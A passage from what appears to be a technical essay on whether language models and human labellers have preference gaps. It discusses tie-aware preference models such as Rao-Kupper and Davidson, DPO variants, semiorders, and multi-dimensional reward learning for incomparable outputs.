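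Other models rarely decline to choose, even when they can. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked people and models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. Models rarely chose the coin flip, though people often did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed the results for a few models, but indecision remained rare.

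The same researchers then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who could choose to flip a coin instead of picking an option. None of the models had expressed indecision before. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 per cent of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had not. Training can therefore change how often a model reports indecision without teaching it which choices people find hard. However, these models were trained to imitate human answers, not on comparisons between outputs.

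*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports near-perfect completeness in most of the twelve models it tested on choices between investment portfolios. Its completeness index is the probability that a model's reply is one of the labels on the menu. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest score, 0.758, because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other replies. The index has little to do with gaps in preferences, since a model with a gap between every pair of portfolios could score 1 by always answering "A".

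### Ladders of improvements

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to a small-improvement test. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and kept the 100 ladders that passed an audit. They then compared every rung of each ladder with the same 30 statements from outside it, using 20 forced choices per pair. If $p_t$ is how often a model chooses rung $t$ over a given statement, coherence in their sense requires

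$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7.$$

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of these curves passed, although the models picked the better of two rungs on the same ladder 97 per cent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size. Without reasoning, 41 per cent of GPT-5.4's curves passed, compared with 54 per cent for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Turning on reasoning raised pass rates by 17 to 33 percentage points across the GPT-5.4 family.

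Ajayi and colleagues treat a failure as intransitivity, because the model seems to prefer A to B and A+ to A, but B to A+. That follows only if every choice expresses a preference. Someone who can't rank B against either A or A+, but has to pick, might take A over B one day and B over A+ the next. Failures were most common for religion and personal freedom, where one might expect such gaps in preferences. Ajayi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, but forced choices can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

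Curves that pass are also ambiguous, because a flat curve counts as a pass. A win rate that stays near one half on every rung would suggest a gap, but one that stays at 0 or 1 may only mean that the statement is much better or much worse than anything on the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves even though it ordered the rungs correctly about 98 per cent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were generally close to 0 or 1, so large differences in value are more likely than gaps to explain most flat curves.

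Gaps should also produce violations of strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if someone chooses $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$, each at least half the time, they choose $x$ over $z$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Labellers choose A+ over A 90 per cent of the time and A over B 50 per cent of the time. The condition therefore requires them to choose A+ over B at least 90 per cent of the time, but they do so only 50 per cent of the time.

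Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found significant violations in seven open-weight models, even after controlling for wording and the order of the options. A single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item could not explain them. A model that switches between several complete rankings often predicted held-out choices better. This resembles the case of two camps of labellers, but it also resembles one person with a gap in their preferences who weighs warmth against restraint differently at each choice. The violations appeared for jokes and moral dilemmas, but also for city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, which have a true order, so they are weak evidence of gaps in a model's values.

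### Preferences that models read about

A model may treat other people's preferences as complete, whether or not its own are. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the preferences of imaginary agents and asked questions about them. The answers to some questions followed from the prompt, for example by transitivity. Other questions were undetermined, so the only correct reply was that no answer followed. The models were much less accurate on the undetermined questions, and in several settings their accuracy was close to zero.

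All four models made a consistent mistake with bundles of items. Suppose someone ranks warmth above restraint and restraint above polish. This ranking doesn't determine whether they prefer a letter with only warmth or one with both restraint and polish, because the first has the best single quality and the second has more qualities. The models almost always applied a lexicographic rule, which picks the bundle with the best single item, even when the other bundle had twenty items. Their answers seldom stated this assumption.

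When the prompt gave a partial order, stating only some of an agent's comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended either to reject the input as badly specified or to rank incomparable items anyway, for instance by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and called items incomparable even though a chain of stated preferences connected them.

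Giving the models an explicit way to say that an answer was undetermined helped on some tasks. Adding "if known" to the question had some effect, and adding a multiple-choice option for "not enough information" had the largest effect. But on partial orders, that option improved Gemini's answers and led Claude to choose it even when the answer was determined. Letting the models write code did not help with undetermined bundles, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

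These experiments test reasoning about preferences described in the prompt, so a model's score doesn't show whether its own preferences are complete. The agent in a prompt may also have a ranking that the prompt leaves out, so an undetermined question isn't necessarily a gap in the agent's preferences. The results are more directly relevant to generative judges, because a judge that applied a lexicographic rule to options a user finds incomparable would create a ranking before the policy received any reward.

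### Before and after preference training

To measure the effect of preference training, researchers need to compare a model with its own earlier versions. Ajayi and colleagues did this for GLM-4.5. Ten per cent of the base model's curves passed their test, compared with 80 per cent for the post-trained model without reasoning and 71 per cent with it.

Much of that difference may come from the method of measurement. The base model was scored by its answer probabilities, and the post-trained model by counts of its choices at temperature 0, where answers are nearly deterministic. Counts often tie from one rung to the next, and a tie passes the test. Probabilities almost never tie, so even the slightest dip counts as a failure. On a measure of how closely the curve fits a steady trend, which tolerates small dips, the base model scored 0.964 and the post-trained model scored 0.957 without reasoning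 and 0.955 with it. Post-training also includes much more than preference training, so even a difference found by measuring both models the same way would not identify the cause.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, came closer to a comparison by stage. They were studying ways to insert beliefs into models, and used decisiveness to check for damage. Their measurements cover OLMo-3-32B after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end of training. They calculate decisiveness from fitted Thurstonian probabilities as the average of

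$$|2P(x \succ y) - 1|,$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. On a scale of 0 to 100, the final Instruct model scored 61.3 and the final Think model, which reasons before answering, scored 33.2. Both came from the same network and differ only in their post-training. Post-training can therefore make a large difference at a fixed scale, although the two models may also handle the answer format differently.

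Training without comparisons can change decisiveness just as much. When Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents describing hidden behaviours, its score fell from 65.3 to an average of 33.4. Calculating decisiveness from fitted probabilities can also hide gaps in preferences. For the condolence letters, the labellers' actual choices give a score of 27, but the earlier Bradley-Terry fit's probabilities give 36, because the fit turns two even splits into mild preferences.

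### A more decisive experiment

No published study appears to have run a small-improvement test, with an option to decline, on the same model before and after ordinary preference training. Results from models deliberately trained to choose stochastically don't show what ordinary preference training does. An experiment could start from an open model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and train several copies with the same prompts, amount of training and KL penalty (if any). The comparisons should come from labellers who can report that they are unable to rank two outputs but must then choose one anyway.

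| Training for each copy | What comparing it with the first copy isolates |
|---|---|
| DPO on every pair, with forced choices | — |
| DPO without the pairs that labellers could not rank | Forced labels |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen outputs only | Learning from comparisons, beyond imitating good outputs |
| DPO with winners picked by coin toss | The content of the labels |

The experimenters would test the original model and every copy on outcomes that did not appear in training. When a model chose two outcomes, A and B, equally often or declined to rank them, they would improve A in steps, such as by raising $3,000 to $3,100 and so on up to $10,000 while the alternative remained the car. They would count a gap only if the model reliably preferred the improved A to the original, still had no preference between the improved A and B, and preferred a large enough improvement to B.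 If a model had complete preferences but answered noisily, each improvement should shift its choices a little.

Small shifts are hard to detect. Distinguishing a 50 per cent split from a 60 per cent one takes nearly 400 independent answers to each question at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With open models, experimenters can read the answer probabilities directly, if they do so for every copy.

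The experiment needs several other controls. Swapping the order of the options would reveal a bias toward answering "A". Responses to pairs of paraphrases should look like indifference, and questions about city populations would show how much inconsistency comes from ignorance or carelessness. Every pair should appear both as a forced choice and with separate options for "equally good" and "I can't rank these". Some pairs should have an obvious winner, to detect models that decline to rank even easy pairs.

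A model that switches between complete rankings could still appear to have gaps in its preferences. Asking about A and B and then about A+ and B in the same conversation would help, because a model that keeps to one ranking throughout should usually choose B both times or neither time. But a model might also do this only to be consistent with its earlier answer. Experimenters could check for this by inserting an answer the model did not give and seeing whether its next choice is consistent with that answer too.

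Finally, the models should carry out some of the choices, for example by sending one of the letters, in case their actions do not match their answers. If gaps were common before preference training and became rarer only in the copy with forced labels, the labels would be the likely cause. If gaps also became rarer in the copy without the unrankable pairs, but not in the one trained only on chosen outputs, learning from comparisons would be the better explanation. If the original model already had few gaps, pretraining or supervised fine-tuning would explain them.

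## Models that allow ties

A Bradley-Terry model divides all the probability for a pair between two results, so it can't predict that a labeller will call two outputs equally good, even when their scores are identical. Two old extensions add a tie as a third result. They still give each output a single score, but they allow outputs with different scores to tie, so they can reproduce the reader's answers about the three condolence letters, though not the answers once someone adds a fourth letter.

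### Two formulas for a tie

In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper considered judges who "may not be able to express any real preference" because the difference between two items is too small for them to perceive. In their model, a win requires a perceived difference larger than a threshold $\alpha$. If $d$ is the score of item $i$ minus the score of item $j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(d+\alpha) - \sigma(d-\alpha).$$

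In terms of Zermelo's strengths, with $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, these are

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \nu p_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,p_i p_j}{(p_i+\nu p_j)(p_j+\nu p_i)}.$$

The extra parameter measures how blunt the judge's perception is. When $\alpha = 0$ there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry again.

Roger Davidson's 1970 model starts from Luce's axiom instead. Davidson wanted the odds of $i$ beating $j$, as against $j$ beating $i$, to stay at $p_i/p_j$ when ties are possible, which they don't in the Rao-Kupper model. He also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Together these requirements give

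$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j+2\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i+p_j+2\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}.$$

Here $\nu$ is a rate of ties rather than a threshold: evenly matched items tie $\nu$ times as often as they don't. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set $\nu = 3$ in the Rao-Kupper model and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's, so that evenly matched outputs tie half the time. With those settings, an item of strength 3 meeting an item of strength 1 has these prospects:

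| Model | Stronger item wins | Tie | Weaker item wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 75% | none | 25% |
| Rao-Kupper | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Davidson | 40% | 46% | 13% |

### How a tie label pulls two scores together

When a labeller records a tie, the Rao-Kupper loss for that pair is, apart from a constant,

$$-\log\sigma(d-\alpha) - \log\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

and its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(\alpha+d) - \sigma(\alpha-d)$. The slope is zero when the scores are equal and positive when $i$ is ahead, so each training step lowers the leader's score and raises the other one. The pull gets stronger as the lead grows. At a lead of 2, with the settings above, the slope is 0.67 for Rao-Kupper and 0.23 for Davidson. It is 0.38 for a Bradley-Terry model in which the developer enters the tie as half a win for each output.

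Davidson's model is closer to that last method than it looks. When $\nu = 1$ the formulas simplify to

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(d/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2).$$

One model that allows ties treats each label as the result of two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, each with half the difference in scores. If the two comparisons disagree, the label is a tie. Up to a constant, the loss is twice the Bradley-Terry loss at half the score difference, with each tie counted as half a win for each response. The fitted scores are therefore twice as far apart as they would be if ties were counted as half-wins in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but the ranking is the same.

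### The first experiments with language models

Researchers began using preference models that allow ties in language-model training in 2024, with language models that are small by today's standards. Developers at the time usually discarded ties. Chen and colleagues cite the technical report on Llama 3, whose developers removed pairs of similar responses before running DPO.

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula inside DPO with each of the two alternatives, and called the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. For Chinese-to-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO did worse when they added the tied pairs to its training data, while DPO-RK and DPO-D did about as well as ordinary DPO on clear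 pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference policy. (The work reached the NeurIPS conference in 2025.)

The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary DPO, which was trained on each tied pair with the marginally better translation marked as the winner. It would have been more natural to count a tie as half a win for each translation. By the equivalence above, DPO with half-wins has the same optimum as DPO-D with twice the $\beta$, so much of DPO-D's advantage may come from treating ties as ties, and little from Davidson's formula.

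At $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in implicit reward between unseen tied translations averaged close to zero under ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, but its standard deviation was 13.2. For most tied pairs, the model gave one translation a near-certain probability of winning, with no basis in the labels. Under DPO-RK, the standard deviation was 1.3.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, asked what happens when people would like to report ties but have to choose. Suppose they follow the Rao-Kupper model with parameter $\nu$ and toss a coin whenever they would have reported a tie. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind learns the difference

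$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}$$

instead of the true difference $d$. The correction always has the opposite sign to $d$, so forced choices make outputs look closer together than they are. With $\nu = 5$, a true difference of 1 shrinks to 0.58. The order survives, because $\hat d$ rises whenever $d$ does.

To get ties without paying labellers, two language models were used to look for them in Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs as tied, and Qwen2 marked about four times as many, 3,553. DPO with a Rao-Kupper loss beat ordinary DPO by the widest margin when every training pair was a tie. Ordinary DPO then has only arbitrary winners to learn from, and the result is weak evidence about how the two methods compare on a normal dataset.

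A third version, *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), used the Rao-Kupper formula with $\alpha = 0.5$ to train two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 20,000 pairs, up to 30 per cent of which were ties. *TODO* predicted preferences more accurately than DPO, even on data without ties. Two responses counted as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same overall quality score, a weighted average over helpfulness, honesty and other criteria. A very helpful response with a dubious claim could therefore tie with a scrupulous but less helpful one. Some of these ties may be pairs that a careful reader would refuse to rank.

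The ties in all three studies came from an automatic measure or a language model's judgment, not from people. In the translation and GPT-4 data, they were ties on a single scale by construction. The experiments show that a tie model works well for outputs of similar quality, but they don't show how well it works for outputs that are hard to compare.

### "Slightly better"

A tie is one grade on a scale that can also include "slightly better" and "much better". Llama 2's developers trained the reward model to score the preferred response higher by a larger margin when the preference was stronger. Other developers gave strong preferences more weight in training, or treated the grade as the probability that one response is better.

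Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, gave the last method a justification. If $z$ is the number attached to a label, the loss is

$$-z\log\sigma(d) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The label $z$ is 1 for a clear win and 0.5 for a tie, so a tie counts as half a win. One proposal is to tell labellers that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer the response, which gives $z = 0.75$ a definite meaning. The theory requires only that the labels be right on average. In simulations with labels from a larger reward model, a one-billion-parameter model reached 76.7 per cent accuracy on an outside benchmark after training on two-way labels, 80.2 per cent with ties added and 81.0 per cent with five levels. Training on ties alone failed completely, because giving every output the same score then minimises the loss.

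Another argument against Rao-Kupper is that developers don't need it. Predicting a draw is useful in football, but a reward model only has to guide training, and an extra parameter is one more thing to tune. This is a fair point if a tie means that people would split evenly between responses A and B, but the argument treats this the same as a labeller being unable to rank them. A labeller who can't rank them isn't estimating what share of the population would choose A, although 0.5 might be their best guess if someone asked.

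Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learned the thresholds from data. Their model divides the range of possible score differences into intervals, one for each grade of preference. With three grades and symmetric thresholds, it is the Rao-Kupper model. They trained reward models on two NVIDIA datasets with seven grades. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the symmetric version beat all three older methods in three of six comparisons. Its main advantage was in predicting the grade. Its predictions were within one level for 72.5 per cent of unseen pairs, against 48.7 per cent for the best older method with thresholds fitted afterwards.

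In this framework, labellers use the middle grade both when they find two responses about equal and when they are unsure which is better. In HelpSteer3, whose form has no tie option, the middle grade can also be an average of labels that disagree. The model treats all three cases as evidence that the two responses' scores are close.

Some work avoids asking for grades. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers the strength of a preference from information recorded alongside the choice, so it can reuse existing datasets. *When Less Is More* (2025) argues that plain two-way choices can recover a ranking more accurately than graded ones. Both papers still treat the target as a position on one scale.

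### Whether a tie is a preference gap

The earlier example of a person who can't detect small differences in utility is a tie model without noise. If A+, B and A have scores of 0.6, 0 and −0.6 and the threshold is 1, the person prefers A+ to A but reports a tie between B and each of the others. A tie model can therefore pass this small-improvement test.

The idea goes back to Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Luce imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and a row of 401 cups running from one to five cubes in steps of a hundredth of a cube. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. If "no difference" were transitive, the person would have to be indifferent between the first cup and the last. Luce kept a utility $u$ for each option and added a threshold $\delta$:

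$$x \succ y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(x) > u(y) + \delta.$$

Preferences of this form are called a semiorder. Authors disagree about what to call two options within the threshold of each other. Luce spoke of intransitive indifference, and *The Parametric Closure Problem* (2015) calls such options incomparable. Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, says only that there is no noticeable difference between them, and points out that this relation can't be indifference because it isn't transitive.

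Improving A+ further can show whether a single threshold explains a labeller's ties, because a semiorder limits how far apart two responses can be if both tie with a third. Let A++ be A+ with a fond memory of the colleague's father added, and suppose the labeller clearly prefers A++ to A+ but still can't rank it against B. The preferences for A++ over A+ and for A+ over A put A++ more than $2\delta$ above A, but the ties with B allow a difference of at most $2\delta$, so no scores fit. If a single threshold explained the ties, two noticeable improvements to A would always make the labeller prefer it to B.

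Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose labellers choose A++ over A+ and A+ over A at least 90 per cent of the time. In a Rao-Kupper model, each of these pairs must then have a score gap of at least $\alpha + 2.2$, so A++ scores at least $2\alpha + 4.4$ above A. B's score must therefore be at least $\alpha + 2.2$ below that of A++ or at least $\alpha + 2.2$ above that of A. The model must then predict that A++ beats B, or that B beats A, at least 90 per cent of the time. The same argument applies to Davidson's model and to any other model in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference in scores and rises with it.

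A single threshold also fails with a different fourth letter. Let B+ be the restrained letter with a better opening line, and suppose that the labeller prefers A+ to A and B+ to B but can't rank either warm letter against either restrained one. The leads of A+ over A and B+ over B each exceed $\delta$, so they add up to more than $2\delta$. The leads of A+ over B and B+ over A have the same sum, but neither can exceed $\delta$. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showed in 1958 that transitive strict preferences over finitely many options fit a single threshold exactly when neither this pattern nor the previous one occurs.

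One could loosen the threshold by splitting it in two. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) uses a lower threshold that a difference must pass before anyone can notice it and an upper one beyond which everyone does. With thresholds of 0.5 and 1, scores of 0.7 for A++, 0 for A+ and B, and −0.7 for A fit the labeller's answers. But A could be noticeably improved at most three times and remain unranked against B, so the model still has a limit, though a higher one. One could also give B its own wide threshold, because restrained letters are hard to judge. That would explain the labeller's answers about A++ but not those about B+.

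A separate threshold for every pair could fit any pattern of gaps, including gaps that remain after any number of improvements. Only the thresholds would then indicate which pairs people can rank, and the scores would still put B somewhere in the order. That order makes sense if labellers have poor discernment and B really falls between A and A+, but it is as much an artifact as the order in the Bradley-Terry fit if they have looked carefully and there is nothing more to discern.

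### What the policy does with tied outputs

The threshold affects how the developer fits the scores, but it doesn't appear in the formula for the best KL-penalised policy. Training therefore shifts the odds towards the higher-scoring of two tied outputs unless their scores are exactly equal. With scores of 0.6, 0 and −0.6, $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy writes A+ about 400 times as often as B, although the tie model counts the two as tied.

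A model that accounts for ties better can even make this worse. Suppose labellers choose A+ over A 90 per cent of the time and call the pair a tie otherwise, and always report a tie when comparing either one with B. The scores in the table come from fitting a Rao-Kupper model, with its threshold fixed in advance, to equal numbers of each comparison. The last column gives the best policy for $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy.

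| Threshold α | Scores of A+, B and A | A+ beats A | A+ and B tie | Policy writes A+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What labellers answer* | | *90%* | *100%* | |
| 1.1 | 0.8, 0, −0.8 | 62% | 45% | 60% |
| 5 | 3.1, 0, −3.1 | 77% | 87% | 96% |
| 10 | 6.0, 0, −6.0 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

A high threshold predicts the ties with B almost perfectly. But A+ can then beat A only if its score is much higher, which pushes both scores away from B's, and the policy responds to those gaps. The fit keeps improving as the threshold rises, so no finite threshold is best. Afsharrad and colleagues proved a similar result for their model and added a penalty on large thresholds. A developer could also raise $\beta$ in step with the threshold, since only the ratio of score to $\beta$ affects the policy. That would weaken the policy's preference for A+ over B but not remove it.

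*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a training method whose reward does not use the threshold. The method enters a language model's moral arguments in a tournament that allows ties, then fits a Rao-Kupper model to the results to estimate each argument's strength. The reward is that strength minus a penalty for length. Training compares each argument's reward with the average of the others. If the letters entered with strengths of 0.6, 0 and −0.6 and equal lengths, A+ would get an advantage of 0.9, B would get 0 and A would get −0.9. Training would push the policy towards A+ and away from A, with B in between.

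Giving tied outputs the same reward wouldn't fix this, because B's two ties would again force all three letters to earn the same.

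## Labels for incomparable outputs and rewards with several dimensions

If a labeller prefers A+ to A and B+ to B but doesn't rank the warm letters against the restrained ones, two scores per letter can explain those preferences, but a threshold on one score can't.

| Letter | Warmth | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A+ | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| B+ | 1.2 | 3.2 |

A+ dominates A because it is at least as good in both dimensions and better in at least one. B+ dominates B for the same reason, but no warm letter dominates a restrained one, or the reverse. Someone who prefers one letter to another exactly when the first dominates the second would give the same answers as the labeller.

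### Preference as agreement among utilities

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok completed a line of work that began with Aumann. They kept von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, and dropped completeness. They proved that such preferences over lotteries correspond to a set $U$ of utility functions:

$$p \succsim q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \ \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

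The agent is indifferent between lotteries $p$ and $q$ if every function in the set gives them the same value, and has a preference gap if one function values $p$ more highly and another values $q$ more highly. The whole set adds no rankings to the agent's preferences, unlike Aumann's single function.

The functions in $U$ don't have to be warmth and restraint themselves. Dominance on those two dimensions is a demanding standard, since no amount of extra warmth would make A preferable to B while B stays ahead on restraint. A reader who would choose a much better warm letter over B needs different utilities, such as

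$$u_w = w \cdot \text{warmth} + (1-w)\cdot\text{restraint}, \qquad 0.4 \le w \le 0.6.$$

As $w$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, A's utility rises from 1.8 to 2.2 and B's falls from 2.2 to 1.8, so which letter ranks higher depends on $w$. Adding 0.2 to both of A's scores, which gives A+, doesn't change this, because B's utility is still higher at $w = 0.4$, by 2.2 to 2.0. Adding 0.5 instead makes A's utility higher at every $w$ in this range, so the reader prefers the warm letter.

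Wang suggests building an AI agent that contains several reward models with slightly different weights and treats a choice as hard when those models rank the options differently. Wang argues that dominance on the objectives alone can't identify hard choices. Someone offered either three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges might be indifferent or have a preference gap, and neither bundle dominates the other in either case. Someone can also clearly prefer an option that doesn't dominate, if the other option is slightly better on some trivial objective. Wang's reward models avoid this problem because each one's weights already specify how much one objective is worth in terms of another.

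The proposal is conceptual, and Wang did not test it. It also needs exact limits on the weights. In the example, adding 0.39 to both of A's scores leaves the gap open and adding 0.41 closes it, but the reader may have no reason to set the limit at a weight of 0.4 rather than 0.38.

### Partial orders over trajectories

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) applies this kind of representation to reinforcement learning. In its setting, an expert compares trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as a single car journey. The expert's preferences form a partial order, with no assumptions about noise or an underlying reward. A utility with several dimensions is compatible with the order if one trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high in every dimension.

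The smallest number of dimensions is the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on the expert's preferences and on nothing else. For A, A+ and B, two rankings are enough. One puts B first, then A+, then A, and the other puts A+ first, then A, then B. They agree only that A+ is better than A. Someone might arrive at these preferences by weighing ten considerations, so a dimension in this sense need not correspond to anything the person values. Finding the smallest number is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large problems. Drago and colleagues give a fast method that may use more dimensions than necessary, but never more than the number of trajectories in the largest mutually incomparable group.

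Comparing policies is harder, even when the expert can rank every trajectory. Suppose one policy writes the best of three letters half the time and the second-best half the time, while another writes the best letter 80 per cent of the time and the worst 20 per cent. If the letters have utilities of 4, 2 and 0, the first policy averages 3 and the second 3.2. If the worst letter has a utility of −2 instead, the second policy's average falls to 2.8. Both sets of utilities fit the expert's ranking, so we can't tell from the ranking alone which policy is better.

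They therefore count one policy as better than another only if it does better under every compatible utility. With a complete ranking, this is easy to check, because the better policy must be at least as likely to produce one of the top $n$ trajectories for every $n$. With a partial order, the same test must succeed for every complete ranking that respects the expert's preferences, and there can be factorially many such rankings. They conjecture that the problem is computationally hard.

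With three letters, B can come first, second or last in a complete ranking that puts A+ above A. Moving probability from A to A+ improves a policy under all three rankings, but moving it from A to B makes the policy worse if B ranks last. The undominated policies are therefore the ones that never write A, that is, every mixture of A+ and B, from always writing A+ to always writing B.

### Letting the expert answer "incomparable"

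Real labels are noisy, and someone has to learn the utilities from them. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the expert give one of four labels: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The probability of each label depends on $\delta$, the list of differences between the two trajectories' utilities, with one entry for each dimension. They ask three things of any such model:

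- If one trajectory is far better in every dimension, the most probable label is a preference for it.
- If the trajectories are equal in every dimension, the most probable label is "equivalent".
- If each trajectory is far better in some dimension, the most probable label is "incomparable".

When scores are a linear function of known features, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more dimensions, no model that meets these modest requirements has a loss that is convex in $\delta$ for all four labels.

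*Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a 2025 master's thesis by Bianconi, gives a short proof that uses slightly stronger requirements. In the example of the letters, comparing A with B gives $\delta = (2, -2)$, and comparing B with A gives $(-2, 2)$. If these differences are large enough to make "incomparable" almost certain, the loss for that label is close to zero at both points. At the midpoint, $(0, 0)$, the two letters are equal in both dimensions, so "incomparable" is very unlikely and the loss is high. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, so this loss is not convex.

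The model that Drago and colleagues propose gives each label a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. With $d$ dimensions, the scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{first}} &= \tfrac12\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i, & h_{\text{second}} &= -\tfrac12\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i,\\
h_{\text{equivalent}} &= \alpha, & h_{\text{incomparable}} &= \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\operatorname{std}(\delta) + \beta.
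\end{aligned}$$

The standard deviation is large when how much better one trajectory is varies widely across dimensions. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly this variation raises the probability of "incomparable", while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the expert's general tendencies to use the last two labels. With one dimension and no "incomparable" label, the model is Davidson's tie model.

The model can reproduce the reader's answers. The table multiplies the letters' scores by 15 and sets $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = -1$ and $\gamma = 0.1\sqrt2$ (about 0.14). The last row uses a more thorough revision of A, with scores of 3.5 and 1.5 before multiplying.

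| Pair | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 91% | 0.2% | 7% | 2% |
| A and B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1% | 98% |
| A+ and B | 12% | 0.03% | 1% | 87% |
| Thorough revision of A, and B | 92% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 8% |

This is close to the earlier set of utilities. With two dimensions, and ignoring $\beta$, a preference for the first letter is more probable than "incomparable" exactly when the first letter wins under every weight on warmth between $\tfrac12 - \gamma/\sqrt2$ and $\tfrac12 + \gamma/\sqrt2$. Here those limits are 0.4 and 0.6. At $\gamma = 1/\sqrt2$ they reach 0 and 1, so a preference requires dominance. If $\gamma$ is higher, the model may label two letters incomparable even though one dominates the other. With four or more dimensions, no value of $\gamma$ both meets the three requirements and prevents that mistake.

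Bianconi also tried to keep the loss convex by giving "incomparable" a constant score and dropping "equivalent". The probabilities then depend only on the sum of the differences, so the loss provides no signal for distinguishing the dimensions. This is again a tie model on a single score, with ties labeled "incomparable".

### How much the labels reveal

The loss of convexity appears in the error bound. Let $N$ be the number of comparisons. If utilities are linear in known features and training ends at a local minimum, then with high probability, and up to logarithmic factors,

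$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{expert's labels} \,\|\, \text{learned model's labels}\big) \;\le\; \frac{C_1}{\sqrt N} + C_2\,P(\text{incomparable}).$$

The constants depend on the number of dimensions and features and on the sizes of the utilities. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which grows with the share of pairs that the expert finds incomparable. The second term disappears if training finds the best possible fit. Drago and colleagues give an efficient way to find that fit for two dimensions with a fixed number of features, but not for three.

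Bianconi's experiments gave better results than this worst-case bound. A simulated expert with three conflicting goals labelled all 44,850 pairs of 300 random walks on a five-by-five grid. An early version of the model, trained ten times from different starting points, reached almost identical losses each time and predicted the labels with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. A closely related model's score fell from 0.90 on the full dataset to 0.68 with 5,000 pairs and 0.31 with 500. The experts were simulated using the models under test, and Bianconi knew of no public dataset in any field that labels incomparable pairs.

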